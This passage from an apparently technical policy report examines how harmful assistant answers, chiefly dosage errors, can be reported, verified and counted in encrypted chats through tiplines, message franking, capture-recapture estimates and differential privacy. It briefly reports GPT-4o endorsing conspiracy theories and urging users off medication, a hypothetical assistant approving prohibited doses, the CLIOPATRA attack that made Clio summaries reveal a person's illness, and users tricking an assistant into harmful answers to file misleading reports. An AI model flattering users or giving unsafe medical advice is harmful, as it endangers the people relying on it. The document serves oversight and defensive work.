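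### The 2021 state elections and tiplines today

Two years later, six Indian fact-checking organisations ran tiplines during elections in four states and one territory. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* examined 580 text claims that 451 people sent to the tiplines in English, Hindi and Telugu. COVID-19 was at its worst in India at the time, and more of the claims were about the disease (215) than the elections (143).

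Fact-checkers rated 138 claims false or partly false and 58 true. The other 384, 66% of the total, received labels such as "out of scope" or "inconclusive". Some users asked for general information, such as the name of India's capital, and others described a real problem without enough detail to check.

Publishing a check took 2.92 days on average for the 2021 claims, and 94% of them had one within four days. In 2019, half of all submissions of a typical claim reached the tipline within five hours of the first, and 90% within 128 hours. If the 2021 claims spread at a similar pace, most people who asked about a rumour did so before the check came out.

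No user in the 2021 data sent claims to more than one organisation. Each tipline therefore seems to have its own audience, and a single tipline may miss what worries people outside that audience.

Tiplines are still in use, although they reach a small share of people on messaging apps. Meedan's *Check*, the software behind many of them, powered 58 tiplines in 2025 and served 143,631 users in 34 languages and dialects, or about 2,500 users per tipline. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that the latest international census of fact-checkers shows an industry in serious difficulty, a year after Meta announced it was ending its paid fact-checking programme.

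Storyboard18's *WhatsApp trials ‘Ask Meta AI’ feature for real-time fact-checking of messages* (2025) describes a trial version of WhatsApp in which users could select a message and ask the app's own assistant, Meta AI, about it. This is much faster than waiting three days. But if people take a rumour to Meta AI instead of a tipline, human fact-checkers may never learn of the rumour or of any mistake in Meta AI's answer.

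### Why an assistant's errors are harder to catch

Tiplines work well for popular rumours because many people can report the same message. If 10,000 people receive a rumour and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of forwarding it to a tipline, about ten copies will arrive on average, and the chance that none arrives is less than 0.01%.

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 people the same wrong advice but words it differently each time. If one in 1,000 people reports it, the tipline receives about ten reports. These may look like unrelated complaints, and software that looks for copies of a message could miss the pattern.

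The reporting rate would probably be lower, too. When a rumour reaches a family group, it takes only one sceptical member, such as a nurse, to report it. Usually only the person who asked sees the assistant's answer, and she may not know enough about the subject to spot an error.

A tipline for assistant answers would also have to tailor its replies. A fact-checker can send one verdict on a rumour to everyone who asks, but a safe dose depends on the person. Someone who may have taken too much medicine also can't wait three days, so the automatic reply should tell them to contact a poison centre or emergency service immediately, before it asks for details of the chat.

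### Grouping reports by claim

To see that ten reports describe the same error, reviewers need to compare what the answers claim instead of how they are worded. Suppose three people who took 1,000 mg of Tylenol four hours ago ask whether they can take the same amount again. The assistant gives these answers:

- "Yes, that should be fine."
- "Four hours is a long enough gap, so you can take your next dose."
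- "You can safely have two more 500 mg tablets now."

All three answers permit a dose that the label prohibits. A reviewer, or a language model whose work a reviewer checks, could record each report as a short entry (paracetamol, 1,000 mg, four-hour gap, permitted) and group the reports whose entries match. The first answer makes no sense without the question, so the tipline has to collect both.

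Matching messages by general similarity is riskier for doses than for rumours. "You can take another dose after four hours" and "You can't take another dose after four hours" are almost identical but give opposite advice. Kazemi and colleagues' text-matching model scored 0.73 overall on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.85 for English and Hindi. That is good enough to sort election rumours, but medical messages need an exact match on numbers, units and negatives such as "can't".

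The record should also include any fact about the user that makes the answer dangerous, such as blood-pressure tablets in a question about ibuprofen.

Once a group has two or three reports, testers can ask the assistant the same question in many wordings to measure how often it fails, which the reports alone cannot show. A single report of a very dangerous answer is enough to justify this test.

### Reporting schemes for chatbots

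Users have exposed a serious chatbot problem without a formal reporting scheme. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and people began posting examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging users to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that public posts exposed the fault because it affected many people and the examples were striking. A chatbot that gave people with kidney disease a slightly wrong dose would attract far less attention.

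Dai and colleagues propose a permanent scheme in which anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience. The organiser decides in advance what pattern of reports will lead to action, and combines the reports over time. They base the scheme on the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination, in which officials investigate when a problem appears more often than expected. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they write that they know of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI.

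The many forms for reporting individual faults suit security researchers better than ordinary users. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 of the most prominent, from companies, security agencies and public databases, though none from Meta. The forms have between seven and 53 fields, and only three accept anonymous reports. Most have a field for the model's name but no standard field for its version or for how the person accessed it, and developers told the researchers they need both details.

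Even AI researchers often did not know which reporting forms existed, so Longpre and colleagues built a shared form with six required fields. It can send one report to several companies and databases, which helps someone who finds a fault in five chatbots. A worried parent using a messaging app would probably still need a report button next to the chatbot's answer.

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) sensibly recommends that such a button offer a short list of harms to choose from, a large comment box and a separate route for the most serious cases. It also assumes the app can send a record of the session with the report, so users rarely need to attach a screenshot.

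Some reporting forms include fields that nobody can fill in when the chat is encrypted. For example, the template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes the number of users affected, but the person reporting knows of only one case, and the deployer can't search other encrypted chats for more.

### Reporting from a sealed chat

A user can report a sealed chat without weakening anyone else's encryption, because she already has the text and can choose to share it. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Christakis and Swire expect Incognito Chat to work this way, with the user sending Meta the exchange she wants reviewed. They call their account of how Meta will improve the assistant a "best guess". Meta's white paper has no section on reporting a bad answer. Meta has a help page on reporting a source or link that Meta AI used, but an answer can be dangerous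 without citing anything.

How much the user discloses determines what a reviewer can learn.

| What the user sends | What a reviewer can judge | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Whether a stated fact is false | The question, which may change the meaning |
| The question and answer | Whether the advice fits the question | Facts that the user mentioned earlier |
| The whole session | Whether the assistant overlooked something, or the user steered it towards a bad answer | The deployer's instructions to the model; proof that nobody edited the text |
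| The whole session with a signed record | The same, with proof of who wrote each answer | Whether the answer is typical, and what the user did next |

One advantage of Incognito Chat for user reporting is that it has no history, so the whole session contains everything the user has told the assistant. In an ordinary chat, an answer may depend on something the user wrote months ago. A full report from Side Chat could include messages from the user's friends.

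Time is a bigger problem, because the chat disappears when the session ends. If a pharmacist tells the woman with the blood-pressure tablets the next morning that the ibuprofen advice was wrong, she can report only what she remembers. That could still be a useful lead for testers. An optional saved copy would let her report the exact answer, even if her phone kept it for only a few days.

The Private Processing report that WhatsApp users can export would be a useful starting point if it covered these chats. Besides the text and the attestation data, it includes the app version, language, time and country code, which is more than many of the forms that Longpre and colleagues examined collect. But none of the fields Meta lists contains a signature on the answer itself, so someone could change "do not take" to "take" in the exported text without altering the genuine attestation data.

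### Proving that the assistant wrote it

Encrypted messengers already have a way to catch forged reports about messages between people, called message franking. It lets a platform confirm that a reported message is genuine, even though the platform could not read the message in transit. *SoK* (2022), a review of moderation in encrypted systems, describes the version Facebook developed.

In outline, the sender's phone combines the message with a random key to compute a tag, a short code that would not match any other text. The phone puts the key inside the encrypted message and sends the tag alongside it. The platform signs the tag without learning what the message contains. The recipient's phone decrypts the message and rejects it if the tag doesn't match. If the recipient reports the message, the phone sends the platform the text, the key and the signed tag, and the platform checks that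 they match.

This check prevents senders from getting abusive messages past it and recipients from reporting messages they made up. *Outside Looking In* (2022), a report on moderating encrypted services, argues that reporting a message this way does not break end-to-end encryption, because a participant in the conversation chooses to reveal it.

With an assistant, the enclave would take the sender's place. It could sign each answer together with the user's question, the time, and the fingerprints of the model and system prompt. The signed record would stay on the user's phone, and Meta would learn nothing from it unless the user sent it. The enclave would have to sign when it answers, because it keeps no copy and could not confirm the answer later.

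*AEX* (2026) describes a similar signature for models accessed through an API. The signature proves that a trusted party linked a particular request to a particular output, but not exactly which model produced the output. In a sealed chat, attestation could help identify the model if the signing key belongs to the enclave that the phone checked.

The signature would also have to cover enough of the conversation to show an answer in context. A user could ask the assistant to write a dangerous answer for a quiz about medical mistakes, then report only the answer, which would be genuine but misleading. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (2025) notes that earlier franking methods verify only individual messages, and sets out to verify parts of a conversation. For an assistant, the simplest rule would be to sign every answer together with everything that came before it in the session.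 A user could still hide an embarrassing message, but the reviewer should be able to see that something was missing.

When one user reports another, the platform is a third party and can reasonably be the only one able to check the report. But when a user complains about Meta AI, Meta itself produced the answer, so researchers, courts and regulators would need to be able to verify the signature without Meta's help.

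Wider verification can put users at risk. Ordinary encrypted messages are deniable, meaning that the recipient cannot prove to others what the sender wrote. *SoK* (2023), another review, explains that franking removes this protection against the platform's moderators but can keep it against everyone else. If anyone could verify a signed record of an assistant chat, an abusive partner who found it on the user's phone could too. The user should therefore decide whether to keep signed records. Another option is to let only a few named bodies verify them.

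*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) suggests a method that needs no added signature. Before choosing each word, a language model calculates probabilities for the possible next words, and these numbers follow a geometric pattern specific to that model. If a company denied that its model had produced a harmful output, a trusted third party that knew the pattern could settle the dispute. But the method requires the probabilities, and a messaging app shows only the words, so a signature from the enclave would be more practical.

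### Estimating how many false claims remain unseen

Researchers who collect both user reports and donated chats can use the overlap between them to estimate how many false claims appear in neither source. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of a fish population. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose that reports reveal 200 different false claims by an assistant about medicines, donated chats reveal 150, and 30 appear in both. The reports therefore caught 30 of the 150 claims in the donated chats, or 20%. If they caught 20% of all the false claims, the total is 200 ÷ 0.2, or 1,000:

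estimated total = (claims in reports × claims in donated chats) ÷ claims in both = (200 × 150) ÷ 30 = 1,000

Together, the two sources contain 320 different claims (200 + 150 − 30), so about 680 remain unseen. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the estimate is rough because the overlap is only 30 claims. The 95% range for the total, seen and unseen, is about 700 to 1,260.

The main assumption, which rarely holds, is that a claim's appearance in one source makes it no more likely to appear in the other. An error about a common painkiller reaches many people, so it is more likely to appear in both a report and a donated chat, while an error about a rare drug may appear in neither. Similarly, the images that people shared most in India's public groups were also the most likely to reach the tipline.

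The following invented figures produce exactly the same counts, although the true total is 2,200.

| | Easy to find | Hard to find | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims that exist | 200 | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| In reports | 100 (50%) | 100 (5%) | 200 |
| In donated chats | 50 (25%) | 100 (5%) | 150 |
| In both | 25 | 5 | 30 |

Most of the overlap comes from the easy claims, so the reports appear to have caught 20% of all claims when they caught only 9%. If researchers could separate the two kinds, they would get the right totals by estimating each one alone: (100 × 50) ÷ 25 = 200 and (100 × 100) ÷ 5 = 2,000. In practice, they might separate common medicines from rare ones, but an overlap of five claims is too small for a precise estimate.

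Other errors push the estimate upwards. If the grouping software misses ten of the 30 shared claims, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500. It also rises if the two sources attract different problems, for example if people report alarming answers but donate mostly routine chats. An estimate of 1,000 is a reasonable minimum only if reviewers have matched the claims carefully and the two sources cover similar subjects.

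Because an assistant can keep producing new errors, researchers should also limit the total to claims about a fixed list of medicines, from one version of the assistant, over perhaps a month. Even then, the total is the number of different false claims and doesn't show how many people received them.

### Floods, staffing and misleading counts

Anyone can send reports to an open tipline, including people who want to damage it. A rival company could submit thousands of complaints about an assistant, or a political group could hide reports of its own rumours among many others. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could use false incident reports to distract regulators from real ones. Kazemi and colleagues recommend menus, which slow down automated senders, and a limit on requests per user.

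In an encrypted chat, a limit on reports per user has to work without revealing who the user is. WhatsApp could adapt its anonymous tokens to give each account, say, five reporting tokens a week. That would stop one account from sending 1,000 reports, but not someone with 200 accounts. Signing the assistant's answers would stop people from reporting invented quotations, but not from reporting genuine answers that they had tricked the assistant into giving. Reviewers should therefore treat every report as a lead and try to reproduce the answer before acting.

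Tiplines need people to review reports. If a tipline receives 1,000 reports a week and, as in the 2021 elections, 66% are out of scope or too vague, 340 remain. At half an hour each, those would take 170 hours, or more than four full-time reviewers. If they could be grouped into 85 different claims, one reviewer could nearly keep up. But finding the 340 usable reports also takes time, and a pharmacist or doctor would have to check the medical ones.

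Software can do some of the sorting. Meedan says a tipline's bot can explain the service to users and reduce the number of messages that nobody can act on. Staff also need protection from the violent and abusive material people forward. Meedan's software can hide potentially explicit images until a fact-checker chooses to view them.

Even a well-run tipline can't show which errors are most common. Suppose 1,000 people receive an absurd answer and 10% report it, while 20,000 people receive an answer with a subtly wrong dose and 0.1% report it. The tipline gets 100 reports of the first error and 20 of the second, although the second reached 20 times as many people.

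Changes in the number of reports can still serve as a warning. If complaints about doses rise from 10 a week to 40 just after an update, testers should repeat their fixed set of dosage questions that day to check whether the assistant's answers have become worse.

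## Collecting statistics without reading the chats

Tiplines and donated chats depend on people choosing to send something. A deployer could count more completely because its own software produces every answer. A program could label each answer as dangerous or acceptable and add up the results without anyone reading a chat. But a total can still reveal information about the people counted, so the designers have to decide where to do the counting, what data may leave the phone, and how much detail to sacrifice for privacy.

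### Summaries of readable logs

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic uses to study conversations with its assistant Claude. Clio protects users from curious staff and from readers of the results, but not from the company itself, which holds the conversations in readable form.

In Clio, a model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted help with, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar answers and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Another model writes a title and short summary for each remaining group, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the correct topic category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

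In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The groups tried out their questions on WildChat, where they could check the model's answers against the text. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, and the errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the chats.

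The tool is also better at discovering harms than counting them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. A correct answer given without caveats may end up in a group labelled "overconfidence". To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable". For medicine doses, the question could be whether the assistant permitted a dose that the label prohibits, and the only options could be "yes", "no" and "not a dosage question".

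Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. But dropping small groups from the results does not always hide them. In Anthropic's example, if 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, anyone can work out that the one missing conversation showed high frustration.

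In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio running on their own machines. They mixed invented medical chats into a public collection, then added chats designed to make the summaries reveal one person's illness. The attacker already knew the target's age, sex and five symptoms. With Claude models writing the summaries, the attack recovered the illness in 26% of cases in a collection of 1,000 chats, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000, though every illness it named in the largest collection was still correct. The main tests left out Clio's last check, which the researchers examined separately and found unreliable.

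Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an outsider would not know when a study was sampling chats or what the study was about. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances might know, and that people already run large networks of automated accounts. Sampling does make it hard to attack a chosen person, because a study that uses one conversation in 1,000 will usually not include the target's chat. A system that counted harmful answers in every chat would not have that protection.

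### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about any one person. It works by adding random noise, in an amount calculated from how much one person could change the result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets that are identical except that one of them has an extra record, and any set of possible results. Then:

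chance of a result in the set with one dataset ≤ e^ε × chance with the other + δ

If epsilon (ε) is 1, one record can raise or lower the probability of a result by a factor of at most e, which is about 2.7. If epsilon is 0.1, the limit is a factor of about 1.1. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance that some methods need, and it is zero in the following example.

Suppose a million people use an assistant in a week and 1,000 of them receive a dangerous answer. Each phone holds one report, "yes" or "no", so one person can change the total by at most one. If a trusted computer adds up the reports, it needs to add noise only once. The noise usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, or about 1.4 people when ε is 1. The published figure would then fall between 997 and 1,003 about 95% of the time.

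If users do not trust any central computer, each phone can add the noise itself. In the simplest method, called randomised response, the phone sends its true answer with a probability of e ÷ (1 + e), about 73%, and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" reveals very little about the user who sent it. If one user in 1,000 is affected, a "yes" raises the chance that its sender is affected to only about 2.7 in 1,000.

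The price is a much less precise total. If nobody were affected, about 268,900 of the million phones would send "yes" by chance. With 1,000 people affected, the expected number is only 462 higher. An analyst can subtract the false reports and scale up what is left:

estimated number affected = (yes reports − 0.269 × users) ÷ 0.462

But the number of "yes" reports varies randomly, with a standard deviation of about 443. Dividing by 0.462 gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 960 people, almost as many as the 1,000 the analyst is trying to count.

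| | Noise added once to the total | Noise added on each phone |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, 1 million users | 1.4 people | 960 people |
| 95% range when 1,000 are affected | 997 to 1,003 | −880 to 2,880 |
| Standard deviation, 200 users | 1.4 people | 14 people |
| 95% range when 2 of the 200 are affected | −1 to 5 | −25 to 29 |

Adding noise on each phone becomes workable with enough users. At the same rate of harm, with about 92 million users, the standard deviation of the estimate would be a tenth of the number of people affected. A messenger with billions of users could therefore use this method to estimate harm globally, but not in a small country.

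The last two rows of the table describe a language that only 200 of the assistant's users speak. Two of them received a dangerous answer, a rate of 1%, which is ten times the overall rate. Even with noise added only once, the published rate could be anywhere from 0% to 2.5%. If the system also withholds results for groups of fewer than 1,000 people, it publishes nothing about these users. Merging them with a larger language group would hide their higher rate in the combined average. For languages with few users, researchers will learn more from test accounts and donated chats.

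Repeated releases also weaken privacy. Under the simplest accounting rule, the epsilons add up, so someone who appears in 52 weekly counts with an epsilon of 1 has a yearly total of 52. To keep the yearly total at 1, each weekly count would need noise with a standard deviation of about 74 people, which would hardly matter for a count of 10,000 but would obscure a count of 50. Dividing users by language doesn't increase anyone's total epsilon if each person belongs to only one group, though each group's count gets its own noise.

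### How much detail the noise removes

Counts are simple, but researchers also want to know what people are asking. With Urania, Google researchers tried to produce summaries like Clio's with a differential privacy guarantee.

The system groups similar conversations using a method with built-in noise, then adds noise to the size of each group and skips the small ones. A model then reads a sample of conversations from each remaining group and chooses up to five words for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the word counts and passes only the most frequent words to a second model, which writes the summary. Because this second model has no access to the conversations, it can't repeat private details from them.

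Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared its summaries with those of a simplified Clio. At the loosest privacy setting, Urania covered 72% of the topics and produced about 3,700 groups. At the strictest, it covered 8% and produced about 300.

Even the strictest privacy setting was not very strict, because the epsilons for its separate steps add up to about 5, which allows one conversation to make a result up to 148 times as likely. Moving from the loosest setting to the next loosest cut the number of summaries by 11% but topic coverage by 36%, which suggests that some kinds of conversation disappear early as the settings tighten. The researchers could not tell which kinds, but rare ones seem likely, and those would include conversations with dangerous answers.

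Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each user, so the epsilon for someone with 20 conversations in the collection can be up to 20 times as large. The guarantee also covers only the published summaries, so the company running Urania can still read the chats.

### Counting inside an enclave

A secure enclave can serve as the trusted computer in the million-user example, if its hardware prevents the operator from accessing it. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that Google already runs.

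The phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy that lists which programs may process it and how much noise they must add. A separate program, running in its own enclave, holds the decryption keys and gives them only to the listed programs. The phone checks that both the key-holding program and the policy appear in a public log. Outsiders can rebuild the programs from open source code and compare them with the log.

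Google has also used the system to sort transcripts from its Recorder app by topic. A small language model in the enclave labels each transcript separately, and only noisy totals for each topic leave the enclave. This is the closest existing example of what an assistant study would need, since a model that can label a transcript "business meeting" could label an assistant's answer "permits a prohibited dose".

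Google's guarantee covers one upload. If a phone uploads every day with an epsilon of 1, its owner's total epsilon for the week can reach 7. Cheu and colleagues plan to let the system combine a person's uploads before adding noise. They also plan to add minimum group sizes, but point out that an operator could get round these by adding fake users. Noise still protects people if that happens.

| Design | What leaves the phone or enclave | Whom the user has to trust | Guarantee |
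|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | The deployer has the whole chat; analysts get summaries and group sizes | The deployer, and the models that remove private details | None in mathematical form |
| Urania | The deployer has the whole chat; analysts get summaries made from noisy counts | The deployer | Differential privacy for each conversation |
| Noise on each phone | One randomised answer per phone | The app on the phone | Differential privacy even against the deployer |
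| Google's enclave system | Encrypted data enters the enclave; noisy totals leave it | The chip maker, the published code and whoever checks it | Differential privacy for each upload |

In their current form, Clio and Urania could not study sealed chats, because both start from conversations the deployer can read. Google plans to run larger models in its enclaves, which would make Urania-style grouping possible there. A simple count would be enough to measure a single known harm.

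### How Scam Alert counts its warnings

WhatsApp is building a counting system of this kind for Scam Alert, which uses a model on the user's phone to look for scams. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing Scam Alert as a limited beta feature* (2026) reported in late August that some Android testers had received Scam Alert.

The system counts scam warnings and what users do about them. It does not count harmful answers from Meta AI.

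Suppose a man has switched Scam Alert on, and a stranger writes to offer him a job that requires a deposit. The model flags the message, a warning appears in the chat, and the man blocks and reports the sender. If he had thought the warning was wrong, he could have marked the chat as trusted. Meta describes what happens next:

1. The phone records one warning and one "block and report" in a separate store. The text of the message is not part of the record.
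2. At a random time when the phone is idle, it asks WhatsApp's server which counts are being collected. As with Incognito Chat, an anonymous credential and an outside relay keep WhatsApp from learning whose phone it is.
3. The phone compares each count's epsilon, delta and minimum group size with limits built into the app. If the protection is too weak, it refuses to take part.
4. It adds up its own warnings and actions over a period such as a day.
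5. It checks by remote attestation that the enclave is running a program listed in a public log, then encrypts the totals so that only the enclave can read them.
6. One enclave gathers totals from many phones and passes them to another, which adds them to a running count and discards the individual figures.
7. From time to time, the second enclave removes results with too few contributors, adds noise and releases the rest to WhatsApp. It limits the number of releases so that the total epsilon and delta stay within a set budget.

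WhatsApp learns roughly how many warnings its users saw and how often they trusted the sender or blocked and reported them. If many people trust senders after a warning, the model may be raising too many false alarms. But a victim who believes the scammer will also trust the sender, so this is only a rough measure of accuracy. The counts also don't include scams that the model missed.

For an assistant, the second problem would remain and the first would be worse. A user who reads a confident answer about ibuprofen has no warning to accept or reject and probably does not know whether the answer is right, so a program would have to judge it.

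A deployer could use Meta's method of comparing versions to test which of two system prompts leads to fewer dangerous answers in sealed chats. In this method, each phone assigns itself at random to a test group, so the company cannot give a chosen person a special model, and the enclave reports a separate noisy count for each group.

Meta has not announced the values of epsilon and delta or published any totals. It promises to show users the privacy settings in the app and to release the enclave's program, the parts of its source code that affect privacy, and a detailed white paper. Until then, outsiders can assess the design but not how strong the protection is.

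No deployer appears to have published comparable figures for harmful answers in sealed chats, though some of the components needed to produce them exist. The scope of the audit by NCC Group (2025) included an "output guard" model for WhatsApp's message summaries, and the logging and metrics inside the enclave. But Meta built the system to conceal its classifiers' verdicts, so it would have to add a protected way to count them.

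### A weekly count of dangerous dosage answers

A first scheme should cover one clearly defined harm, such as the assistant permitting a dose of paracetamol or ibuprofen that the local label prohibits. It needs a classifier in the enclave and a way to count each user only once, even though the enclave cannot identify users and keeps no record of their requests.

The phone can solve the counting problem. After each answer, the enclave sends the phone the classifier's verdict. The verdict is encrypted along with the text and is always the same length, so nobody can guess it from the traffic. At the end of the week, the phone puts its user into one of three categories: no dosage question, dosage questions with no flagged answer, or at least one flagged answer. It sends that category to a separate counting enclave and deletes its own copy. Every phone that used sealed chats sends a report, because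 otherwise sending one would reveal something about the user.

Each account gets one anonymous reporting token a week, which limits both the noise needed and the number of false reports. The chat enclave should sign the verdict so that a modified app can't forge one.

Suppose 2 million people in one country use sealed chats in a week, and 40,000 of them ask one dosage question each. The assistant permits a prohibited dose for 300 of them. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, so it flags 270 of those answers and 397 harmless ones, 667 in all. If the weekly epsilon is 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 people, and the published count will be within 30 of 667 in 95% of weeks. Someone who used the assistant every week would have a total epsilon of 5.2 for the year.

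The deployer then has to correct the count for the classifier's errors, using a sample of dosage chats from users who agreed to let people read them. The correction brings the count of 667 back to 300 if the assumed error rates are right. But if reviewers have labelled only 1,000 harmless answers, the classifier's specificity is so uncertain that the corrected figure could be anywhere from zero to about 520. The privacy noise adds an uncertainty of only about 34.

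In this example, the classifier is a much bigger obstacle than privacy. To reduce the uncertainty from false alarms to about 45 people, reviewers would need to label roughly 38,000 harmless answers. At a minute each, that would take more than 600 hours. The sample also has to resemble real sealed chats, so some of it should come from volunteers who record their own sealed chats.

The scheme would be much better at detecting changes. Suppose an update raises the number of people given dangerous advice from 300 to 450. The expected number of flags rises from 667 to about 800, an increase of roughly three times the ordinary variation between two weeks. The deployer would notice this increase even if it was unsure of the true level, as long as it kept the same classifier and people kept asking similar questions. Testers could then use their fixed set of questions to check whether the assistant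 had become worse.

A fourth category, for users who proposed a prohibited dose and were refused, would help estimate how often people ask for too much, a number missing from the specification for dosage tests. The classifier would make mistakes here too. If it misread 1% of the permitted doses as prohibited, it would add about 380 people to a true total of perhaps 2,000.

| Part of the scheme | Choice |
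|---|---|
| Harm | The answer permits a dose of paracetamol or ibuprofen that the local label prohibits |
| Classifier | Runs in the chat enclave; the deployer publishes its weights and error rates |
| Contribution | One category per account per week |
| Counting | A separate enclave, which never receives any text |
| Release | Weekly for groups of at least 1,000 users, with an epsilon of 0.1; longer periods for smaller samples |
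| Correction | Error rates from consented chats, measured again after each change to the classifier |
| Published with each count | Epsilon, delta, minimum group size, assistant version, and separate margins for noise and classifier error |

### Attacks on the counting system

An operator who wants to learn about one user can surround her report with fake ones. Cheu and colleagues give an example in which Alice's data belongs either to a "normal" category or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". The system decides how much noise to add using the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per user. The operator adds 82 fake users with one category and 17 with two. The 83rd percentile then equals Alice's own number of categories, so the noise setting reveals whether her data includes the "embarrassing" one.

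Google's system avoids this by adding noise both when it chooses the setting and when it publishes the counts. The dosage scheme avoids it more simply, because every phone contributes exactly one category and there is no setting to choose.

Enclaves can also leak information without anyone breaking the encryption. The length of an encrypted message, the time a program takes, or its pattern of memory use may reveal something about the data. Google's system does not yet protect against these side channels. Differential privacy doesn't help either, because it limits only what the published totals reveal.

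Attackers could also target the anonymous credentials and the relay. In its audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing, Trail of Bits found two ways that changing the keys for these parts could reveal who users were. The general danger is that a server could give one phone a unique key, then recognise whatever that phone sends. Trail of Bits rated both faults as medium severity, and Meta at least partly fixed them before launch. Scam Alert's counting system uses the same kinds of parts, so it needs its own audit.

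If someone breaks into an enclave, the damage depends on what phones have sent there. An attacker could read transcripts in Google's system but only small counts without names in Scam Alert's. This is a strong reason to keep the dosage count and the chats in separate enclaves.

Phones could also add a little noise as a second defence. With an epsilon of 5 on the phone, about one report in 150 would be false. In the million-user example, this would raise the standard deviation of the total from 1.4 to about 83 people, which is tolerable for a count of 1,000. If a thief stole the raw reports, about 87% of the "yes" reports would be false, because so few people are affected.

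### The objection to secondary use

Even a perfectly secure count uses people's conversations for something they did not ask for. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) argues that if an AI feature processes encrypted content away from the user's device, that content should be "exclusively used to fulfill that user's requests", and no third party should be able to see or use it without breaking the encryption. A footnote extends these limits to anything derived from the content.

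A count of dangerous answers is derived from the content of chats, so it would break the rule no matter how much noise was added. The rule follows from the normal guarantee of encryption that an outsider should not be able to learn even whether a message contains a particular word.

The argument also concerns how such a system could be used later. In a summary written for a conference talk, Knodel and colleagues warn that companies could stop treating encryption as a basic guarantee and start treating it as a bonus they routinely give up for convenience. A system that can count dosage answers could, with a different classifier, count questions about abortion or a planned protest. Differential privacy would not prevent this harm. It hides whether one woman asked about abortion, but not that many women in her region did, and a government could act on the total.

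How far the rule applies to a chat with an assistant is debatable. A message to a friend isn't meant for Meta, but someone who opens Incognito Chat is using Meta's own product, and an accurate answer is part of what she asked for. However, Meta told users that even it could not see these conversations, and many people would take that to mean that it learns nothing from them. NCC Group described a similar aim for WhatsApp's message summaries, that the data would not be "used for any other purposes". A deployer that started counting without telling people would break the spirit of those promises, however encryption is defined.

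One reply is to ask for consent. Scam Alert is off by default, and an assistant could ask users separately for permission to include them in the dosage count. Knodel and colleagues accept opt-in consent as a basis for offering AI features but do not treat it as an exception to the rule on secondary use. Consent is harder to obtain for Side Chat, which draws on messages from people who may never see the request, so those chats should stay out of the count.

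Requiring consent also makes the counts less reliable. If 5% of users agree, the dosage example yields about 33 flagged users a week, and the noise could move that figure by 30. Releasing one count every three months, with an epsilon of 1.3, would use the same yearly budget, and the noise would rarely exceed three people in a count of perhaps 400. But the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, as chat donors do, and counting over a longer period would not correct for that.

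Published code offers a different protection. If the phone sends data only to programs listed in a public log, a deployer can't secretly replace the dosage classifier with one that detects discussion of protests. A deployer could also publish the classifier's weights, as Meta does for its scam model, so that researchers can confirm what it looks for. That would not reveal the main model. The weak point is the app, which contains the limits on epsilon and the rules about which programs to accept. Because the deployer writes the app's updates, outsiders have to keep checking them.

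Those checks are easier when the classifier has a narrow purpose. Researchers can test whether a classifier responds only to doses of two medicines, but they could hardly test one that looks for "harmful content". Even a narrow count sets a precedent, which a government that wants compulsory scanning could cite as proof that the technology works.

These replies do not satisfy the rule that Knodel and colleagues propose, and a deployer should not claim that they do. But they are a reasonable argument for an exception that each user opts into. Someone who asks an assistant about medicines has an interest in knowing how often it gets doses wrong, and she cannot learn that from her own chat. Counting users by default would be much harder to justify, because many of them would have chosen a sealed chat so that nobody could use what they wrote.

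## Reducing harmful answers and slowing their spread

A deployer whose assistant approves unsafe doses can act both before the user reads the answer and when the user shares it. Research on WhatsApp misinformation mostly concerns sharing, because WhatsApp doesn't write the rumours its users share and can only slow their spread.

### Refusals, filters, referrals and blocks

The first safeguard is the model's training. People write examples of good refusals for the model to imitate, then compare pairs of its answers. The developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones these people prefer. A model trained this way should refuse to explain how to build a bomb even when no filter is running.

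The second is a safety classifier that scores the question and the draft answer. If the score passes the deployer's threshold, the user sees a refusal instead. In a sealed chat this happens inside the secure enclave, so Meta sees neither the question nor the refusal.

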